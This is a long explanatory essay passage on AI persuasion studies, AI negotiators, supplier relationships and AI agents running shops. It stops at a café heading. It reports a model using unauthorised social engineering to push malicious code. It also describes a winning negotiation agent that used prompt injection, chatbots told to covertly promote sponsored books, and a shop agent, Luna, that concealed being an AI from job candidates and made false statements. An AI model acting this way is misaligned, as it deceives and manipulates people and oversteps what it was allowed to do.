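The weakest human persuaders were 132 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Another 87 had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions that everyone would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically already held about 10,000 such conversations.

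AI moved opinions further than any of the four groups did. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them. The figures are points on the 100-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
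| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

AI's effect was about 13 points, enough to move someone from mild disagreement at 45 to mild agreement at 58. The table compares each group with AI's average across all three experiments. The debaters trailed by a wider margin, 6.0 points (4.6 to 7.4), when compared with only the models in their own experiment.

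Some people could be much more persuasive than the human average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of the 275 people who took part in the first two experiments. The largest estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's average in those experiments.

### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the result to how much information the AI delivered. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Over a whole conversation, the AI made about 37 checkable claims and the debaters made about three. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinions.

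That is a correlation, so the researchers also tried to close the gap from both sides. First they coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions, where the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote about ten more words per message and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and they still lost to the AI by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7).

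Then the researchers slowed the AI down. They delayed its replies by about 92 seconds and told it to write messages as short as the debaters' had been. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers reset it every day. If *E* is the length they wanted on average, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the conversations already finished, the next day's target is

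(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

If a model was meant to average 51 words per message but had averaged 60 by the halfway point, it would get a new target of 42. By the end, the slowed AI averaged 55 words per message and about 12 claims per conversation. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

People who talked to the slowed AI rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of feeling understood were only about 7 points lower, and they found the AI more human. This fits the explanation that slowing the AI mainly reduced the information it gave rather than its warmth.

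This explanation is incomplete. The slowed AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was only about as persuasive, so the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average or they were doing something else well. The researchers also changed length and delay together, so we don't know how much each mattered. And the rules slowed the humans down by barring them from pasting in prepared text or starting to type while they waited for a reply, so a salesperson with ready-made answers would have been faster.

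The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. The workshop owner could check a claim about the housings with a ruler, but might not notice a false one about steel prices in another country.

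### Who has the low bandwidth

Text held the humans back more than the AI in these conversations, although the limits view emphasizes how it holds back an AI. The human debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, less than a quarter of normal speaking speed, while writing didn't slow the AI at all.

If the AI is more persuasive than a human because it delivers more information, it should lose much of its advantage on the phone, where it can't usefully talk much faster than a human. This is a prediction, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. If it's right, an agent with a strong factual case about the misplaced mounting holes should put it in an email, while a human buyer with the same case might do better to call.

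The sales manager also has to read the email. A 294-word reply takes about 70 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. Participants in the experiments were paid for their time, but a sales manager with forty other messages may stop after the second line.

### Asking for money

Agreeing with a policy costs nothing, so the fourth experiment tested whether people would donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus. Then either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK exchanged messages with them and tried to persuade them to give some of the bonus to Save the Children. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023.

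Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6) and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0), a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). Some summaries, such as Clark's in *Import AI 462*, give 10.8 pence, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.

People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. But canvassers usually talk to people face to face, and here they had to type. The experiment shows that the AI is better at fundraising by text, but it is weak evidence about who would do better in person.

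### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants to answer again. Of these, 2,782 gave their opinions a second time, most of them about ten months after the first. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

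This often wouldn't be a problem for an agent buying housings, because once the owner has agreed in writing to replace the faulty ones, the agreement stands even if the owner is less convinced by next spring. Lee's co-conspirators, however, would have to stay convinced. An AI could keep writing to them, but these experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### Signing petitions and choosing books

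Getting someone to act may also require different methods from changing their mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to give their name and email address on a separate web page. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second.

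In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight ways of persuading people. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model mix all the methods raised it most, by 23.7 points. Opinions moved most among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

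So the large number of facts that let the AI beat the debaters may not be what gets people to act. It might not explain the donations either, since nobody tested a slowed-down AI on those. The results also support the idea that an AI gains more from finding willing people than from persuading reluctant ones. If the workshop owner already wants the order, asking which day the job could start will probably achieve more than sending another page about the agent's company.

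Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied purchases more directly. They had 2,012 e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When people used a search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. The share was slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. When they also instructed it to hide what it was doing, 40.7% chose one, and only about 15% of people reported noticing any bias.

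The chatbot's most effective technique seems to have been making the other books less appealing. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats about the others or described them without enthusiasm. The chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation, so this association doesn't show that the tactics caused people's choices.

People probably cared little which of several appealing books they got, and they had come to the chatbot for advice. The sales manager at the workshop hasn't asked the agent in the housings order for advice, and expects a buyer to argue for its own side. But if the buyer's company asks an AI to compare three workshops, that AI is a requested adviser, as the chatbot was, and raising a few mild worries about two of them might be enough to send the order to the third.

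### Whether it helps to know that an AI is writing

Some early research suggested that people discount what an AI tells them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. If people generally did this, a rule that AI must identify itself would remove much of its influence.

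However, people can call an argument unpersuasive and still be moved by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after they read an AI-written message about a policy. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. They were 1.04 points less effective with the AI label than with the human label, though the true difference could range from 2.89 points less effective to 0.80 points more. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. Older people were an exception, responding somewhat less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

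Labeling a chatbot as AI also did not make it less persuasive in a study of live conversations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive chatbot in July 2026, just before a European Union rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves took effect. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information.

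A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to conceal its aim. The effect on this group was only 6.3 points. People seem to discount a message more when they learn that the chatbot was hiding its aim than when they learn only that an AI wrote it.

Even warning people about a chatbot's motive doesn't always make it much less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues told some readers that the chatbot would promote certain books and marked those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that explicit warnings about chatbots that flatter their users slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

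The agent therefore probably loses little by telling the workshop that it is an AI, at least when it is arguing about drawings and delivery dates. It may also lose little by admitting that it wants a lower price, because sellers already assume that. None of these experiments tested whether people would give an AI 30 days' credit.

### Getting people to listen

All of these effects depend on people reading what the AI writes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbots covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,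 whenever the topic could be raised naturally. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (0.305 to 0.412), while eight weeks of hints moved them by 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069). In a yes-or-no vote on a basic income, the conversation would shift 21% of people and the hints would shift 1%.

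Four in ten of the people who were meant to get the hints never saw one, because the chatbot had no chance to bring one up in their conversations. But even among those who did see one, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The hints were also much shorter than a proper argument. A conversation with hints typically included 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an openly persuasive conversation. Even so, people who got the hints were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

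This counts against one version of the workaround view, in which an AI that people use every day gradually changes their minds without their noticing. It doesn't rule out that an AI could do this if people relied on it for years or felt attached to it, since three months with an unfamiliar assistant is a short time. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more broadly that if political campaigns and intelligence agencies already had superhuman persuaders, we should see the results, and we don't. That is fair evidence that reaching people is hard, though a successful covert campaign would be difficult to see.

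An AI that can write to the person whose help it needs doesn't have to wait for an opportunity. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions a model that was trying to solve a cyber security challenge in the summer of 2026. Without authorisation, it used social engineering (manipulation to get round security) to try to make the maintainer of an open-source project accept malicious code. The model needed to persuade only the maintainer, which is closer to the situation in Lee's argument than an election is.

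### Strangers with a pound to lose

Hackenburg and colleagues list several limits to their results. Their participants had volunteered for paid studies and might be easier to engage than other people. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the human persuaders in the research. The stakes were low, and the persuaders and the people they wrote to were strangers who never met face to face. Identity checks on messaging platforms may also keep an AI from reaching people.

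The limits view relies mainly on the last four of these. Lee's claims that people listen to those they trust, and that presence persuades better than text, are about situations the experiments left out. An AI that out-argues a debater the reader doesn't know might still be less persuasive than someone the reader knows. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts building relationships as part of persuasion, along with holding attention and shaping what whole groups believe. A single conversation about a policy tests very little of these abilities.

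But the experiments undermine the idea that an AI is worse than a human at persuading by text alone. In conversations of about the same length, AI moved opinions roughly one and a half times as far as champion debaters did, and nearly three times as far as ordinary people. Lee had doubted that an AI would persuade people much faster than a human does, and whether these results count as "much faster" is debatable. Still, the agent is clearly not at a disadvantage against another stranger who writes to the workshop. A buyer who has been ordering from the same owner for ten years is harder to compete with, and none of the debaters or canvassers had that kind of history with the people they tried to persuade.

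## Buying from a supplier: relationships, bargaining and AI negotiators

A buyer who has ordered from the same workshop for ten years can expect better treatment than a stranger who writes well. Some of that comes from liking, but much of it is commercial, because the workshop hopes the orders will continue. This is a relational contract. The economists Rudder and Dillon explain that the two sides keep to such arrangements because of the future value of the relationship, not because a third party such as a court enforces them. The seller gets more predictable demand, while the buyer gets a better chance of supply during shortages, help when goods turn out badly, and sometimes credit.

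Firms rely on relationships partly because a contract can't cover everything. The order for 2,000 housings can specify the metal's thickness and the position of every hole, but it probably won't set out what happens if the painting firm shuts for a fortnight, or who pays if the buyer's drawing has a mistake an attentive machinist would have noticed. Going to court takes time even when the contract is clear, and for an order this small the lawyers could cost more than the housings.

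### What manufacturers do instead of suing

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, most of them connected with Wisconsin manufacturers, about how they used contracts. Many barely used them. Buyers sent purchase orders with their own terms printed on the back, sellers replied on forms with different terms, and neither side usually read the other's. One packaging manufacturer checked its orders from a few days in each year from 1953 to 1956 and found that between 59.5% and 75% of them, depending on the year, had no agreed terms or no binding contract.

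Macaulay asked ten purchasing agents about cancelling orders. All expected to be able to cancel if they paid the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel, although the law would also have made them pay the seller's lost profit. Sellers generally accepted this. "You can't ask a man to eat paper," said one from a paper manufacturer. Another interviewee said that if something went wrong, "you get the other man on the telephone and deal with the problem." Macaulay also asked 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers about lawsuits, and none had been involved in a contract case that went through a trial.

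An AI agent can write a forty-clause contract in a minute, and a cautious developer might tell it to. But some of Macaulay's interviewees thought that a detailed contract showed a lack of trust, and that the other side would then do only what the contract required. Unusually demanding buyers also become known in the trade, and get only what they can force out of suppliers.

Several things kept these firms honest, and an agent can use only some of them. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years. The salesman passed on gossip about shortages and coming price rises, took the buyer to dinner and sent a present at Christmas. The top executives of the two firms might belong to the same country club. An agent that works through text can't do much of this. But buyers also withheld payment until they were satisfied, took their next order elsewhere, and sometimes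 sent the supplier's managers a graded report card, all of which an agent can do without a body. However, a new agent that has paid in advance to get past the credit check can't withhold payment if the goods are defective.

Macaulay also found that most manufacturing deals left little room for honest disagreement, because the goods were standard or experts had written a specification, and somebody could test what arrived. Such deals suit an agent that works only through text. A lawyer and an auditor both told Macaulay that most contract disputes came from ambiguous specifications, and an agent can check a drawing for ambiguity more patiently than most people would. But the agent still has to think of the right requirement. Engineers at one car-parts firm had several times described in detail how a supplier should build an expensive machine, but forgotten to say what the machine had to be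 able to do. The equivalent mistake with the housings would be to give every dimension but not say that the lid has to close over a circuit board.

The interviews are more than sixty years old, and Macaulay warned that the choice of firms might have biased them. They show what people in business did, but not how much money they made or saved by doing it.

Research on New York's dressmaking industry comes closer to that. Uzzi (1996) found that dress firms with close ties to their trading partners were more likely to survive than firms that dealt at arm's length, but that past a certain threshold, survival became less likely as ties grew closer. According to *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks* (Uzzi, 1997), close ties save time and help firms adapt and find agreements that suit both sides. Past the threshold, firms become vulnerable to outside shocks or stop hearing about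 what goes on beyond their own circle. The survival figures don't prove that the ties kept firms in business, because a healthy firm is also a more attractive partner. But the threshold matters when comparing an agent with a well-connected human, because a buyer who has used one friendly workshop for ten years may not know that a new one across town charges a fifth less.

### Why Lagos importers get on a plane

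*The value of face-to-face* (Startz, 2016) quotes a magazine article about Emmanuel, a Nigerian shoe importer. In 2004 he ordered ten shipping containers of shoes from a supplier that used cheap glue. The shoes fell apart on the voyage from China, and he couldn't save any of the containers. He started again by moving to China, where he could oversee every detail himself.

The full study, which Startz (2021) released under the same title, covers 620 Lagos importers of goods such as clothes, phone chargers and brake pads, and the 3,907 purchases they made in 2013 and 2014. Although 88% used a smartphone and most dealt with suppliers by phone call and text message, 61% travelled on business at least once in the two years. A trip to China cost $2,238 on average, more than the $1,936 they spent on transport, customs and port charges for the goods they bought there.

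Startz argues that the trip solves both a search problem (finding out what is on sale) and a contracting problem (making sure that a supplier who has taken the money sends the right goods). Startz estimates that importers who ordered remotely got styles that were on average 1.7 months out of date, and paid 15.5% more.

The higher price comes from a model of how a buyer keeps a distant supplier honest. Suppose the buyer pays in advance and can't sue. A housing costs the supplier *c* to make and sells for *P*, and the supplier thinks there is a probability *δ* that the buyer will return after each honest delivery. Honest dealing earns *P* − *c* on this order and perhaps the same again on later ones, which comes to (*P* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*) on average. A supplier who keeps the money and sends nothing earns *P* once. Honesty is therefore worthwhile only if

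(*P* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *P*, which simplifies to *P* ≥ *c* / *δ*

If a housing costs $10 to make and the chance of another order is 95%, the buyer has to pay at least $10.53. If the chance is 80%, the lowest safe price is $12.50.

Under this formula, the safe price is high for an agent that plans to write to fifty workshops every time and take the cheapest. Each workshop would be right to think that the agent probably won't be back, so *δ* is low. By shopping around, the agent weakens the supplier's reason to treat it well. The effect is strongest if only this buyer's future orders keep the supplier honest. A workshop that worries about online reviews or its standing in the trade has other reasons to be honest, and Startz expects the problem to be smaller where reputation counts for more.

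The importers didn't travel less as they got to know a supplier better. If they had been going mainly to build rapport, the trips should have become less necessary after a few years. They seem instead to have gone to see the goods and pay for them on the spot, which they needed to do again the next time. This is good evidence that presence is valuable in trade, mostly because a visitor can inspect things, but much weaker evidence that it matters for rapport.

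An AI agent can pay someone else to inspect the workshop, but Startz argues that hiring an agent or a financial service "simply transfers the contracting problem onto another party". The inspector might take a bribe from the workshop, or never go there. In Startz's model, few importers would buy an escrow service like the one the online marketplace Alibaba offered. Hiring a third party helps only if that party can solve the problem more cheaply, for example because it visits the same industrial estate every week. An AI system that places hundreds of orders could use one inspector for all of them, who would then risk losing a lot of future business by cheating.

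Startz estimates that consumers' welfare from these imported goods would rise by 14% if both problems disappeared, by 7% if only the contracting problem did, and by 4.5% if only the search problem did. None of this comes from an experiment, and importers who travel may differ from those who don't. Unit costs were 32% lower overall for goods bought on a trip, but only 14% lower when Startz compared the same importer's purchases from the same country with and without travel. The 14% figure is close to the model's 15.5%, which makes the model more believable. The estimates also describe small traders. The median importer took in about $27,000 a year from these goods, so an air fare to Guangzhou was a much more serious expense than it would be for a large retailer.

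### How people bargain by email

A buyer and a supplier have to reach a deal before either can cheat or be loyal, and email makes reaching one harder for people than they might expect.

The first of two experiments in *Schmooze or Lose* (Morris, Nadler and colleagues, 2002) compared bargaining by email with bargaining face to face. The clearest difference was that people who emailed exchanged less personal information. An earlier version of the paper (Morris, Nadler and colleagues, 2000) reports that email users made more complicated offers covering several issues at once, which is a strength, but asked fewer clarifying questions. They tried to make up for the missing warmth with explicit remarks about the relationship, but these did less to prevent mistrust.

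In the second experiment, half of the pairs had a short personal phone call before they began to email. Those pairs felt more rapport, planned to be more trusting but no less ambitious, and did better financially and socially. The earlier version reports that this was mainly true of pairs of a man and a woman, so the call may not help everybody.

In a similar experiment, 72 pairs of law students, one from each of two American universities, bargained by email over a company car. In 35 of the pairs, the students first talked on the phone for five or ten minutes, with instructions not to mention the car. Only three of those pairs failed to agree, compared with 14 of the 37 pairs who didn't talk. In nine of those 14 failures, the last offer would have left both sides better off than walking away. Misunderstandings were common among the pairs who hadn't talked, and they tended to blame them on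 the other side's bad motives. Pairs who had talked told each other more about which parts of the deal mattered to them, and made fewer hints about buying elsewhere.

Drolet and Morris (2000) had strangers talk either in person or by telephone, then separated them to play a game in which each could gain at the other's expense. Those who had met in person were more likely than those who had talked by phone to settle on the outcome that was good for both.

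An agent can now phone a supplier, but it's less clear whether it can make small talk. In these experiments, both people had a life outside the exercise. An agent will remember to ask how the sales manager's marathon went, but it has no personal life to talk about in return. If it invents one, it is lying, and the manager may find out. The experiments didn't test small talk from a caller who disclosed that it was an AI.

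Across the experiments run by about 2005, people who bargained face to face were on average less hostile and made more profit than those who used the phone, video or text, though results varied a lot between experiments. In *Negotiation, Information Technology, and the Problem of the Faceless Other*, Nadler and Shestowsky review some experiments in which meeting in person led to better joint deals and others in which it made no reliable difference. They also describe a case where sellers with more technical knowledge than the buyers could "fast talk" them into a worse deal over instant messaging, but not over email, which gave the buyers time to think.

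That result should worry the workshop if the other side is an AI agent. An agent needs almost no time to think or look something up, and in the persuasion experiments much of AI's advantage came from how much it could write in a short time. A sales manager negotiating with one should probably avoid live chat and reply by email the next day.

The main drawback of email negotiation between people is that they miss deals they should have made. A missed deal hurts a buyer with one possible supplier a lot, but it hurts an agent with fifty workshops on its list much less, because the agent can try the other 49 if a sales manager takes offence and stops replying.

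### What happened when AI agents bargained

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition to find out which kinds of AI negotiator do well. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent, which produced about 120,000 negotiations. One of the three scenarios was the sale of a chair, where every dollar one side gained, the other lost. The other two, a tenancy and a job offer, involved several issues, so each side could give way on what it cared about less.

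The researchers used another model to score the written instructions for warmth, meaning how much they emphasised friendliness and empathy with the other side's needs. Warm agents reached agreement more often in both kinds of scenario, and the agents they dealt with were more satisfied. In negotiations over several issues, warm agents also earned more points overall and created more value for the two sides together. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Agents whose instructions emphasised dominance claimed more of the value when they reached a deal.

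Whether a warm or cold style is better depends on what happens when talks fail. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and saves $3,000 each time, while a cold agent closes 60% and saves $4,000. The warm agent's savings average $2,700 per negotiation and the cold agent's $2,400. If only one workshop can make the housings, the buyer should use the warm agent. If fifty can, the cold agent can try another workshop whenever talks break down, and it will soon get its $4,000. It will also have annoyed some workshops, which will matter if the buyer later needs one of them in a hurry.

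Vaccaro and colleagues report that the winning agent in the competition combined ordinary negotiation preparation with techniques specific to AI. One effective technique was prompt injection, which means writing a message that another AI system treats as an instruction. It won't work on a human sales manager, but it might work on a program that answers requests for quotations. The agent buying housings is also vulnerable, because it reads whatever the workshops send it.

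By the time of the paper, 259 people had also completed 1,550 negotiations against the agents. Their satisfaction ratings correlated at 0.54 with those from AI counterparts, so people and AI systems agreed somewhat on which agents were pleasant to deal with.

People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways, so warmth might not explain the whole effect. The model was also small, and current ones would presumably bargain better. A larger gap, which a newer model wouldn't fix, is that the game ended after the bargaining and nobody had to deliver the chair. A good part of a supplier's value shows up after the sale, for example in how it deals with a loose leg.

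Large firms already use AI agents to negotiate with real suppliers. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Walmart adopted software from the company Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its human negotiators couldn't have handled one by one. These suppliers already sold to Walmart and presumably wanted to continue. A supplier who accepts new payment terms from the software is making a deal with Walmart, which will still be there next year and employs people entitled to sign. Because the software acts for Walmart, it starts each negotiation with Walmart's payment record and future business to offer. An agent that buys housings for an established firm has a smaller version of the same advantage, while AI-run shops that must find their own suppliers are a harder test.

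### When the familiar workshop is worth its price

An agent's clearest strength as a buyer is that it can ask many sellers for a price. Gupta, Samaniego de la Parra and Shenoy (2026), in *Do search frictions in retail cause upstream misallocation?*, found that shops in Lusaka, Zambia, pay widely different prices for identical goods, even within one market, and that the differences persist. Giving the shops information about prices made them up to 8.7 percentage points more likely to buy from a new supplier. For international trade, *Firm‐to‐Firm Trade* (2026) estimates that the difficulty of matching buyers with sellers is as great an obstacle as the costs of getting goods from one place to another (iceberg costs).

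A buyer has to weigh the saving against the risk of worse treatment when a batch is defective. The figures in the following calculation are invented.

Suppose workshops' prices for one housing are spread evenly between $18 and $22. The company's regular workshop charges $20, so 2,000 housings cost $40,000. If the agent collects *n* quotes from other workshops, the lowest will on average be

$18 + $4 / (*n* + 1)

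With three quotes the price is $19, which saves $2,000 on the order. With 39 quotes it is $18.10, which saves $3,800. A human buyer can get three quotes in a morning, so about half of what the agent saves by shopping around doesn't require an AI.

Now suppose the mounting holes are in the wrong place. The regular workshop remakes the housings within a week, and the delay costs the company $3,000. The cheapest stranger already has the money. It blames the drawing and offers a partial refund after six weeks, by which time the company has lost $22,000. The difference is $19,000. If both workshops have the same probability *p* of delivering a bad batch, the regular one is the better choice when

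*p* × $19,000 > $3,800, or *p* > 20%

The answer depends heavily on how much a delay would cost. If the company can't launch a product without the housings, the stranger's slow response might cost $95,000 more than the regular workshop's quick one. The table shows how likely a bad batch has to be before the regular workshop is worth its higher price.

| | Ordinary order (extra loss $19,000) | Product launch (extra loss $95,000) |
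|---|---|---|
| 3 quotes, saving $2,000 | 10.5% | 2.1% |
| 39 quotes, saving $3,800 | 20% | 4% |

One bad batch in five is a high rate, so the agent should usually take the cheap quote for an ordinary order but stay with the workshop that will answer the phone for the launch.

Assuming that both workshops are equally reliable favors the stranger, because the lowest of 39 quotes may come from a firm that misread the drawing or plans to save money on the equivalent of glue. Suppose the regular workshop delivers a bad batch 5% of the time. On an ordinary order, the stranger is worth using if its rate is below about 18%. For the launch, its rate would have to be below about 4%, which is lower than the regular workshop's.

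The agent can also make a bad batch less expensive. Suppose it pays half in advance and the rest after an inspector has measured the housings at the workshop. The inspector charges $600, which reduces the saving to $3,200. But the agent learns of any fault before the goods leave, while it still holds half the money, so the extra loss on an ordinary order falls from $19,000 to perhaps $7,000. The regular workshop is then worth its price only if more than 46% of batches are bad. An honest inspector who visits for a few hours can therefore replace most of the protection the relationship provided.

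The calculation leaves out the effect on the relationship. The regular workshop remakes housings in a week because it expects more orders, and it won't keep doing that for a buyer who leaves whenever another workshop is a dollar cheaper. Macaulay noted that buyers could order the same item from two or more suppliers so that one supplier's failure wouldn't stop the assembly line. An agent could similarly give most of its orders to one workshop and a few to others, and it would also learn from the others' prices whether the first has become expensive.

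A new agent acting on its own account has no regular workshop, so it must choose among strangers for its first order. It can gain a regular workshop by ordering again, paying on time and sending clear drawings, all by email. The online teams that learned to trust each other within three weeks suggest that this needn't take ten years.

Buying by text works well when a drawing or part number fully describes the goods, somebody can check them on arrival, many firms sell them, and the buyer could survive losing the deposit. The housings meet all these conditions unless a launch depends on them. Text works less well for fashionable shoes, because the buyer has to see what is new and a fault in the glue may not appear for weeks. It also works less well in a shortage. After the Second World War, according to Macaulay, sellers of some goods were rationing them, and buyers had to have built up goodwill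 beforehand to be treated well. An agent that wrote to forty workshops in such a market might get no quotes.

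## What happened when AI agents ran shops and a café

Walmart's software negotiates with the company's existing suppliers, but an AI agent that opens a shop has to find its own suppliers, staff and customers. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, has set up several such shops since 2025.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

The first shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month in the company's San Francisco office in spring 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and chatted on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also pay people from Andon Labs by the hour to restock the fridge.

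Claudius was good at finding things to buy. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. But it never had to persuade a real supplier, because its email tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this clear to Claudius.

The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave a discount to anyone who pressed for one. An employee asked why it had a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when they made up nearly all its customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

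The second phase went better. According to the follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Claudius now had a database of customers and orders, a web browser, and a record of what it had paid for each item. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before promising anything.

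Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the store credits, and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message to Claudius, Cash reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the gap by more than $60. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash.

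Claudius still had no body or legal position in the second phase, when its results improved, so the lack of these can't have been the main cause of its early losses. Better tools and a newer model more likely explain the improvement. Customers had also grown tired of pressing it for deals.

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. The agent again ordered stock and set prices, and was supposed to make a profit. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), it went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away everything it had.

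### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market, which opened in April 2026, was a much larger trial. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the founders of Andon Labs, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave the debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. Luna also had email, a phone line and security cameras, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

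Luna did most of the setup by message and phone. It found painters on the review site Yelp and sent them an enquiry, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. It also commissioned a muralist, chose the stock, advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired staff. Luna did not tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post.

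Andon Market's website published Luna's own account, *On Running a Real Business*, 13 days after the shop opened. It lists decisions from that week that no human had approved beforehand, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell local artists' work, and changes to staff schedules. Luna's statements aren't entirely reliable, though. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), refers to false statements Luna had made about signing a lease and ordering products.

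Day-to-day management was harder. Luna prepared the shop for its first day but failed to schedule any staff, according to SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026), and it kept ordering candles. By September it had $60,000 left. An SFGate reporter quoted on Slashdot found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

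That bank balance is a poor guide to what the shop costs. Five months' rent is $37,500. If the rent comes out of Luna's account, it would explain nearly all of the missing $40,000, so sales or Andon Labs must have paid for most of the wages, stock and use of the model.

### A café in Stockholm

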